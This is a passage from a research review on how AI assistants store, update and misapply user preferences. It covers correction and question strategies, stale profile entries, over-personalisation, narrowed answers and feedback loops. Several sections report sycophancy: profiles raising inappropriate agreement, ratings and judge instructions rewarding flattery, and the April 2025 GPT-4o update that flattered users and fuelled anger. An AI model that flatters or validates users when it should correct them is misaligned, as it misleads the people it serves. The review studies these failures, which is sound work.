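Suppose Kate switches from Coke to coffee at some point during 100 requests. An agent that ignores corrections and never asks can't tell when she switches. Even if it knew that she would switch once, and that every moment was equally likely, its best strategy would be to change drinks halfway through. It would then make 25 mistakes on average, and that number grows in proportion to the number of requests. An agent that updates its notes after the first correction makes one mistake each time her preference changes.

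Questions deal with ambiguous requests. Under the paper's assumptions, a well-chosen question with *m* possible answers cuts the chance of a mistake to at most 1/*m*, and *k* such questions cut it to 1/*m*ᵏ. If preferences change *K* times over *T* requests, of which a share γ are ambiguous, the expected number of mistakes is at most

*K* + γ*T* / *m*ᵏ.

With two changes and 30 ambiguous requests out of 100, the limit is 9.5 mistakes with one four-way question per ambiguous request and about 4 with two.

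The proof that corrections are necessary applies to an agent that asks only when its notes leave a request ambiguous. An agent that sometimes checked entries it was sure about ("Still Coke?") could discover a changed preference without making a mistake first.

### Tests with simulated users

Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on household and office tasks, in which a robot had to fetch or put away the right object for each of 40 users. They also tested it in an online shop, where it had to buy one of three products, or nothing, for each of 20 users. A language model played the users, except that a fixed program judged the purchases.

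Each agent learned the users' preferences with feedback, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences and repeated both stages. The table shows the share of test tasks each agent got right. Guessing would score 25%.

| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shop, original preferences | Shop, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
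| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It rarely asked anything, because its old notes seemed to cover every request. In the shop, all three agents with memory did better after the change, perhaps because they had by then been through a second round of learning. Comparing results within a column is therefore more informative than comparing them across columns.

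Corrections account for most of the benefit. Adding questions raised the final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. Questions helped more during the learning stages, when they prevented mistakes that the corrections-only agent had to make before it could learn. With both questions and corrections, a stronger model, GPT-4.1, scored 82.3% and 78.8% on the household tasks but did no better in the shop.

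The simulated users were also unusually clear when they corrected the agent. One said, "I've completely flipped my preferences", then named the old drink and the new one. The prompt for detecting a change includes an instruction to look for phrases such as "used to like". Someone who just says "Coffee, please" gives no such clue, and could mean coffee today or coffee from now on.

### When the agent misreads a correction

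The guarantee of about one mistake per change depends on every correction revealing the right action and the agent storing it properly. But a model could dismiss the correction as uninformative, summarise it wrongly or merge it into a note that keeps the old preference. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system also doesn't explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

Suppose the agent absorbs each correction with probability *r*. It makes one mistake after a change, makes another with probability 1 − *r*, a third with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected number is

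1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … = 1/*r*.

If users object to half of the agent's mistakes and the agent learns from 80% of those objections, *r* is 0.4 and each change leads to 2.5 mistakes on average.

An average value of *r* can understate the number of mistakes. Suppose the agent always absorbs corrections about half of its entries, but does so only 20% of the time for the other half. The average *r* is 0.6, which suggests 1.7 mistakes per change. The true average is three, because the agent makes one mistake per change in the first half and an average of five in the second. If the agent misreads a particular user's objection the same way every time, *r* is zero for that entry and the error never goes away.

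### How long a wrong entry lasts

New errors keep arising while the system repairs old ones. Let *a* be the probability that a right entry becomes wrong during one interaction, because the user's preference changes or the system overwrites the entry by mistake. Let *c* be the probability that the system repairs a wrong entry during one interaction. If a share *w* of the entries is wrong now, the share after the next interaction will be

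*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*a*.

The value of *w* settles at *a* / (*a* + *c*), where repairs balance new errors. A wrong entry lasts 1/*c* interactions on average. The table uses assumed rates and starts from a profile with no errors.

| Assumed rates | Wrong after 5 interactions | After 20 | After 50 | Long run | Average life of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.05, *c* = 0.20 | 15% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5 interactions |
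| *a* = 0.05, *c* = 0.05 | 20% | 44% | 50% | 50% | 20 interactions |

A test that stopped after five interactions would show little difference between these two systems, although one ends up with two and a half times as many wrong entries as the other.

Users mostly notice a wrong entry when the assistant acts on it, so *c* depends on how often that happens. If a system uses an entry in one interaction out of four and applies 80% of the corrections, *c* is 0.20. At one interaction out of sixteen, *c* is 0.05. Rarely used entries are therefore the most likely to be wrong. Treating unedited answers as approval, as CIPHER does, would lower *c* further.

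Making the system quicker to rewrite its entries raises *c* but can also raise *a*, since the system will more often replace a correct entry after misreading a single message. If both rates double, errors last half as long, but the share of wrong entries stays the same. The model also leaves out how the profile influences the user's later feedback, which could change both rates.

### Wrong, outdated or not retrieved

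Suppose an assistant recommends a historical biography to someone who wants a contemporary novel. This mistake can have several causes, which need different fixes.

| Cause | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | The user once bought a biography as a present, and the assistant recorded a taste for biographies | Checking the inference before storing it |
| Stale inference | The user used to like biographies but now reads novels | Noticing the change and updating the entry |
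| Failed retrieval | The profile says "prefers novels", but the assistant didn't find that entry | Better search |

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) examines 25 recommendation errors made by a memory system and attributes 16 to outdated memory and seven to incomplete retrieval. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the assistant suggested a historical biography. Because the sample is small, the true share of errors due to outdated memory could plausibly be from about 45% to 80%.

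In other tasks, most errors came instead from incomplete retrieval, which caused 18 of 25 errors in recalling stored information and all 25 in reasoning about it. The simulated users stated their preferences and any changes to them in the conversations, so the systems had little opportunity to make wrong inferences, such as overgeneralising.

Retrieving a relevant memory can cause an error if the memory is out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) included questions asked after a user's temporary interest, such as planning a cruise, had ended. When GPT-5.5 answered from a summary of the user that it wrote and kept revising, it relied on the outdated interest 25.7% of the time. Mem0 stores dated facts and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question, so it can retrieve the cruise plans even after the trip is over. With Mem0, GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest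 51.4% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues based their users on real social media activity, which helps make the histories realistic. But each synthetic user in the source dataset is sampled from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. Some apparent changes in a user's taste could therefore be differences between people.

### When the user never states the change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer a change in preference from events in a user's life. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but doesn't say so at the time. Later, the model must choose the most suitable of five answers, one of which fits the old preference.

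Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, was right 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. When a preference had changed, all 25 models showed a fairly small tendency to choose the old one. On average, the old preference accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors had been evenly spread.

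A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues separates failure to update from failure to retrieve more clearly. For 200 questions, they gave the models only the relevant conversations, so the models no longer had to search. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. The scores rose to 49% and 69% when the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, so the models had often failed to infer it from the conversations alone.

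People could usually infer the new preference from the conversation. Three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, then chose among five possible new preferences. The majority picked the intended one in 86.7% of 60 cases. The annotators had an easier task than the models because the researchers told them which preference might have changed.

The same two models were less accurate when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations, scoring 21.5% and 42.0%. They had been instructed to record changed preferences in those notes. A written profile can leave out the clues that would have let a model infer the change later.

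### What happens as the history grows

*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on 15 months of synthetic activity by ten users across 16 apps. After every three months of activity, the systems had to describe each user's current profile and use it for tasks such as setting search filters or drafting a reminder.

Between the first and last tests, scores for describing the profile fell by 4.4 to 16.7 points out of 100. Scores for acting on it rose by 1.2 to 4.9 points for four systems and fell by 1.5 points for the fifth. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each task depends on one particular record. A longer history often repeats a fact in different forms, so an assistant choosing search filters can find something useful even if it misses the original record. Describing the profile is more likely to require the original.

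The systems' scores for acting on habits were stable but low, at only 5% to 10%, so they had little room to fall. One task gave the scenario "Sunday 9:15, coffee just poured" and expected a reminder about the user's weekly budget review. The same systems scored 52% to 57% when asked about habits directly, so the information was often in memory, but nothing in the scenario pointed to it.

Most of the decline in describing profiles came from preferences, where scores fell by 11.3 to 26.5 points. Users rarely stated their preferences, so the systems had to infer them from many small choices. One system, SimpleMem, correctly reported for nine months that a user liked technical white papers and webinars. By the last test, it had merged so many records of workshops and cooking into its summary that it reported only that the user liked hands-on learning.

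Systems that kept old information well didn't always adopt new information. A-Mem, which links and revises its notes, had the best final score on habits that hadn't changed, but its accuracy on preferences that had just changed fell from 89% at the second test to 39% at the last. Accuracy fell less for two systems that added new entries without merging them into old ones, from 88% to 63% and from 85% to 59%. Keeping entries separate preserves evidence of the change, but the assistant still has to be able to tell which entry is current.

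Uddin and colleagues also found that memory systems relied more on outdated information as histories grew. Their scoring method deducts points when an answer uses such information. The average deduction for six memory systems rose from 18.2 points out of 300 with a week of history to 29.5 with three months. The deduction fell for models that read the conversations directly, but only because the longer histories didn't fit into their input, so they missed relevant information.

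### Knowing when to ask

Asking the user could prevent many of these errors, but agents often don't ask. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ordered deliveries and booked restaurants and travel for 56 simulated users. Claude models averaged 46.0% on tasks that depended on the user's preferences, but 27.4% when the agents also had to get other information first, by asking the user or searching. The paper reports that agents often went ahead without this information, though these tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

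Even a perfect profile would leave some errors. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the users' true preferences, the best family of models still averaged only 52.7%. The agents often failed to apply the preferences they had been given.

An assistant also needs some idea of when a preference has probably changed. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks to measure how often new experiences change preferences. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and about two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of 470 events. The true figure may be lower, because people's ratings also vary when their preferences haven't changed.

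An assistant that rewrote a user's profile after every life event would therefore usually be wrong. After a promotion, for example, it would do better to ask whether the user still wants detailed explanations than to assume they now want short ones. If the survey figure applied, the assistant would ask about roughly six events for every one that had changed a preference. It could ask less often by waiting until the preference next affected an answer.

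### Deciding what to write to a profile

A system can also try to keep errors from entering the lasting profile by using a gate, a check after each interaction that determines whether to add what the system has just observed. The checker that Zhang and colleagues trained to flag doubtful traits does a similar job.

Li (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Memory*, used records of people watching short videos to test a gate on updates to their profiles. Each profile was a numerical average of the videos a person had watched, not a written description. The gate compared each new video with the person's long-term profile and recent viewing, then estimated the risk that adding it would make the profile a worse match for their later viewing. Li trained the gate on what people watched next and evaluated it on what they watched after that.

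The table shows how often an update made the profile a worse match for later viewing, and how close the match was on average (1 is the maximum).

| Policy | Updates written | Harmful updates, as a share of all cases | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write nothing | 0% | 0% | 0.7448 |
| Write everything | 100% | 22.45% | 0.7537 |
| Write everything at half strength | 100% | 13.63% | 0.7518 |
| Write a random selection | 78% | 17.47% | 0.7517 |
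| Use the better of two gates | 77% | 14.54% | 0.7530 |

The gate prevented about a third of the harmful updates, more than blocking a similar number of updates at random. But the figures imply that only about 35% of the updates it blocked would have been harmful, and the profiles' average match was slightly worse than when the system wrote every update. Giving each new video half the usual weight made harmful updates rarer still, but worsened the average match further.

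Three standard recommendation models predict what someone will watch next, but their confidence scores were little better than chance at identifying harmful updates to a record of preferences. Correctly predicting that someone will watch a tap-repair video this afternoon doesn't mean a system should record a lasting interest in plumbing.

The results may not carry over to written profiles, where one false sentence can do more damage than one video averaged with many others. A gate could also block evidence of a real change, because a new preference looks unlike the long-term profile at first. If a gate prevents a third of new errors, reducing *a* from 0.05 to 0.033, and *c* stays at 0.20, the long-run share of wrong entries falls from 20% to 14%. But if the gate also blocks half of all repairs, *c* falls to 0.10 and the share rises to 25%. A safer design would apply the gate only to what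 the system infers and let the user's explicit corrections through.

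## When an inferred preference changes the answers and the feedback that follows

A stored preference affects later answers, and those answers affect what the user says next. Suppose a profile wrongly says that the mortgage customer in Leeds prefers short answers. The mistake could then reinforce itself in three steps:

1. **The profile changes the answer.** The customer asks about remortgaging and gets three sentences.
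2. **The answer limits what the customer can react to.** They never see a full explanation, so they can't show that they would have preferred it.
3. **The system treats the reaction as new evidence.** The customer types "thanks", and the system records another sign that they like short answers.

Researchers have measured the first step repeatedly, though mostly with invented users. For the second step, they have measured how personalisation narrows answers, but not how narrower answers change people's feedback. For the third, there is evidence that users' reactions can reward the wrong behaviour, but the evidence that a system then grows more certain of a mistake comes mainly from simulations.

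### How irrelevant text in a profile affects an answer

Over-personalisation means letting a stored trait affect an answer that it should not affect. It can happen because a language model writes one token at a time, and any text in its input can change which token comes next. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a gift for a cat. The user's stored preferences had nothing to do with cats, but they made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely, and the answer drifted towards a party. Feng and colleagues attribute this to attraction bias, a model's tendency to reuse words and styles already in its input.

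They also gave models a request and one stored preference, and asked whether the answer should ignore the preference, take it into account or depend on it entirely. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time and the four models between 6% and 38%. With three to eight irrelevant preferences, people ignored them all in 75% of cases, compared with 12% for the best model. The models had instructions to check whether each preference applied.

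Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the results are mixed. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst with one irrelevant preference and best with several.

Their proposed remedy is to consider how the user worded the request:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory).

Suppose someone who likes strong rhythms asks for music to fall asleep to. The stored memory of that taste makes fast music a plausible wish in general, which raises the last term. But someone who wanted fast music would be very unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the middle term is tiny. In one test, a model handled every preference correctly in about 1% of requests without this method and 24% with it.

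A profile can also change a model's reasoning while the answer still looks sensible. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 422 questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking, such as how to handle a dispute at work. They sorted each step of a model's written reasoning by the value it appealed to, then compared the sequence of values with and without a personal detail. In all four models, details such as age, occupation or disability changed the sequence more than meaningless filler did. In one example, the reasoning moved from protection and ethical responsibility to emotional depth and authentic connection. Fang and colleagues treat such shifts as warning signs rather than proof of harm.

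None of this shows what a wrong preference does. Wang, Wu and colleagues came closer in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026), where they reversed the preferences in some profiles, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B. The answer also switched sides in 94.8% of cases. A model that follows a profile this closely will presumably follow a mistaken entry as readily as a correct one.

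### What the user doesn't get to see

Wang and colleagues also measured how much personalisation narrows answers. They combined 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice, and pooled the suggestions that models made for each request into a list of about 20. They then marked which suggestions would be useful to each person. The main measure is

useful-item recall = useful suggestions the answer includes / all suggestions useful to this person.

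If ten ways of saving for a deposit would suit someone and the answer mentions four of them, recall is 40%. The table shows recall for four of the 13 models tested, and the average for all 13.

| Model | No personal information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
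| Qwen3-32B | 77.8% | 50.4% | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| Average of 13 models | 81.3% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 39.6% |

The useful suggestions that models left out depended partly on the person's gender, age and physical health. Telling a model to consider first whether it needed the personal information did little to reduce narrowing. GPT-5.4-mini's recall rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no personal information. The same instruction greatly reduced irrelevant references to the profile in several models, so a model can stop mentioning a trait and still leave out options because of it.

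The size of the effect is uncertain. In a regression in the same paper, on 200 person-request pairs, the profile appears to account for a fall of only about 5.5 percentage points. A model also drew up the lists of useful suggestions, although human annotators agreed with about 84% of those they checked. Fewer suggestions may also be an improvement if the answer explains them better.

Narrow answers matter for the feedback loop because users can respond only to what the assistant wrote. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) expresses this formally: every user message after the first can depend on the model's earlier answers. The paper also cites evidence that people use a model less after seeing it make errors. If badly served users leave, the remaining feedback comes disproportionately from satisfied users.

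A calculation shows how a system could go wrong. Suppose people who like short answers don't complain about a short answer 90% of the time, and people who like full answers don't complain about one 80% of the time. Silence is then weak evidence, and should multiply the odds that someone likes short answers by only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. A complaint should halve the odds (0.1 / 0.2).

Suppose someone who likes full answers receives ten short ones, complains about two and lets eight pass. If a system interprets these reactions correctly, each silence multiplies the odds that the person likes short answers by 1.125, and each complaint halves them. Starting from even odds, it reaches 1.125⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 0.64, or a 39% chance that the person likes short answers. But a system might treat each silence as if the person had seen both answers and chosen the short one. If it assumes such choices match the person's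 preference 70% of the time, each silence multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each complaint by 3/7. The odds become (7/3)⁶ ≈ 161, so the system wrongly puts the chance that the person likes short answers above 99%.

These rates are invented. To estimate real ones, a developer would have to know how often people dislike an answer but don't object, which requires asking them.

### When a profile makes the assistant more agreeable

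Agreement is a useful test of this feedback loop because a user profile can make a model agree more, and users may reward it for agreeing. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues measured what they call inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or questioned.

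The researchers, mostly at Meta, wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, with each message designed to elicit agreement. They sent the same messages to 14 models, varying only what came before them. A language model graded each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit approval and compared it with notes on whether agreement was warranted. The grading model's verdict matched the human one in about 92% of 398 test cases.

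| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 points |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A profile of someone else | Little change |
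| A long technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 points |

The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

Personal conversation made the model agree more, even when the conversation came from a different person. The model can therefore become more agreeable without information about the current user's views, and personal talk may be enough to cause this. Length alone can't explain the increase, because equally long technical conversations slightly reduced agreement.

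The matching profiles were accurate, so the 6.97-point loss came from personalisation, not from wrong inferences. A profile of someone else had little effect, but it was usually about unrelated matters, so this result doesn't show that errors are harmless. A wrong entry about the message's topic, such as "distrusts vaccines" for someone who had asked about side effects, could have a much larger effect.

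Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar pattern using real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 students sent the study's chatbot an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then gave models either the conversations or a profile based on them, and asked for advice on personal conflicts in which the person asking might be at fault. Profiles increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

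Jain and colleagues also asked the students how well explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations reflected those views more only when the model had inferred them accurately. Claude inferred the views of 45% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini those of 71%. When a model gets someone's politics wrong, its answers may still be slanted, but towards views the person doesn't hold. People have more reason to object to this than to flattery, so the error may be easier to correct.

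### When feedback rewards the wrong answer

If users generally preferred undeserved agreement, any system that learned from their choices would become more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three datasets of human comparisons between pairs of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

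There were exceptions, though. When users made invalid claims about morality or other people, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages, while Community Alignment uses annotators recruited to represent diverse values. People may be more willing to reward agreement with their own claims, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

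Ratings from ordinary use raise the same concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for cases in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Even the most common severe risk, distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Some people who had sent messages Claude drafted for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

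A rating given straight after an answer can't capture this kind of regret. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose asking people again after a related event. The customer in Leeds may like a three-sentence answer about remortgaging until they are billed for an early repayment charge that the answer didn't mention.

A model used as a judge can also reward agreement if its instructions encourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for ones likely to encourage agreement and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two sets of grading instructions for each value, one stressing the value and one stressing its opposite. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, although nobody had asked it to write rules about agreement.

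The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with each set. For every prompt, the model wrote several answers and the judge scored them. Training favoured or discouraged answer *i* according to

A_i = (r_i − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

An answer's value depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. Two answers that score 7.2 and 7.0 get values of about +1 and −1, as would two that score 9 and 2. Scoring that slightly but consistently favours agreement can therefore strongly influence training when the answers are otherwise equally good.

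After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with instructions that stressed the values and 36.93% with the opposite instructions. The gap grew from 0.34 points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. With a neutral judge, inappropriate agreement averaged 37.89%, so stressing the values raised it by about two points.

The experiment used 20 values selected to show the effect, while 20 chosen at random produced gaps in both directions. It therefore shows that well-meaning instructions can cause a systematic error that training amplifies, but not how often this happens. The judge also scored general qualities rather than one user's preferences. A preference judge told to reward answers that "suit the user" might make the same mistake, but the experiment did not test this.

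### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback can alter a deployed assistant and then make the altered version look successful, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

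The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that memory increased it generally.

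OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically.

The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the model then does better in a trial based on those ratings. A developer needs a second measure that doesn't favour flattery.

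OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company concluded it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would also test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to testers' impressions and allow behavioural problems to block a release even when user trials went well.

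This is the best-documented case of feedback changing a widely used assistant for the worse. However, OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment separating the causes. A company might never notice similar harm from one user's mistaken profile, because the harm would hardly change its overall figures.

### When recommendations become the user's history

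*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulates the third step directly. In one test, a language model recommended films to 1,143 people, starting from their real viewing records. In each of five periods, the system recommended as many films as the person had actually watched. It then added its recommendations to the person's history in place of the films they had watched, and retrained on the result.

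Park and colleagues looked at which item in the history received the most attention. Attention measures how heavily the model weights each part of its input. For 86% to 92% of people, the item was a film the system had added. Recall is the share of the films people went on to watch that the system recommended. It fell by up to 6.19% between the first and last periods. When half of the added films were ones the person had actually watched, recall rose by 23.74%, and a film added by the system received the most attention for only 45% to 65% of people.

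Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the system increasingly relies on its own recommendations. A simpler explanation is that the model gives the most weight to recent items. The system had supplied all the recent items in the first version and half of them in the second, so this weighting would produce percentages close to those observed. Even if this explanation is right, the system's guesses would have displaced the person's real choices as evidence, and the recall results suggest that this does some harm.

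The simulation does not include reactions from real viewers. In the first version, every simulated viewer accepts every recommendation, which Park and colleagues describe as a stress test and not a realistic setting. Real viewers reject many suggestions, and a system that records those rejections has a chance to correct itself.

In a second test, retraining didn't remove errors from inferred profiles. GPT-4o guessed people's personal details from the films they had watched, and got occupation wrong for 93%, age for 74% and gender for 25%. It described many as film critics, an occupation that doesn't appear in the data. Some of these errors may reflect a mismatch in labels, but the error rate for occupation stayed above 93% as the system retrained, because further rounds of its own recommendations gave it no new information about anyone's job.

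### Counting the same belief twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a similar loop could entrench false beliefs across a whole population. People tell a language model what they think, the model learns from them, and people then treat its answers as independent confirmation, so they count their own opinions twice.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate a quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. A belief that travels from the AI to everyone and back returns with its weight multiplied by

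(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

If this value is at most 1, the group eventually finds the truth. If it is greater than 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence accumulates, and the group becomes certain of something false. At 1.1, the weight of an early mistake grows about 117-fold in 50 round trips. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the value above 1.

For one person and a personalised assistant, N − 1 is 1, so the condition becomes λ₁ · λ₂ > 1, which means at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. A profile can meet this condition if the assistant gives a user's "thanks" more weight than it deserves and the user defers to the assistant's advice. However, the mathematical model concerns beliefs about a fact, and users usually have better evidence about their own tastes than about the world.

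Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano. Each had an opinion on a controversial topic and repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics tested, the group moved towards one extreme. The researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

The real data give weaker support for the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in a year of WildChat messages. It fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as expected under the hypothesis if newer versions have learned from users. But other things may have changed at the same time, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

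They also followed the most active 1% of users over time, controlling for differences between them. Updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two. The analysis measured the variety of what users wrote, not whether a system had misjudged their preferences.

### Following real users over time

No published study appears to have followed the same people for months as a model inferred their preferences, changed its answers and received their feedback. Jain and colleagues came closest with two weeks of students' real conversations, but they generated the personalised answers afterwards, so those answers couldn't influence what the students wrote. Li and colleagues' 13-week survey of life events recorded how people's preferences changed, but not how an assistant responded.

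Other work includes little long-term testing. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a five-day trial of a personalised assistant with seven people, three of whom stopped after the first day. Those who finished may have been the people the assistant suited best. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which tests assistants on synthetic data, suggests a long study with real users as future work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* acknowledges that repeating its comparisons after three days doesn't capture longer-term changes.

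Such a study would need to show people answers that their profile would normally rule out. For example, an assistant could ignore a random tenth of its stored preferences each time it answered. The customer in Leeds would then occasionally get a full explanation of remortgaging, and the researchers could compare the customer's reactions to full and short answers. They could also ask the customer directly which they prefer, and check whether the profile became more or less accurate over the months.
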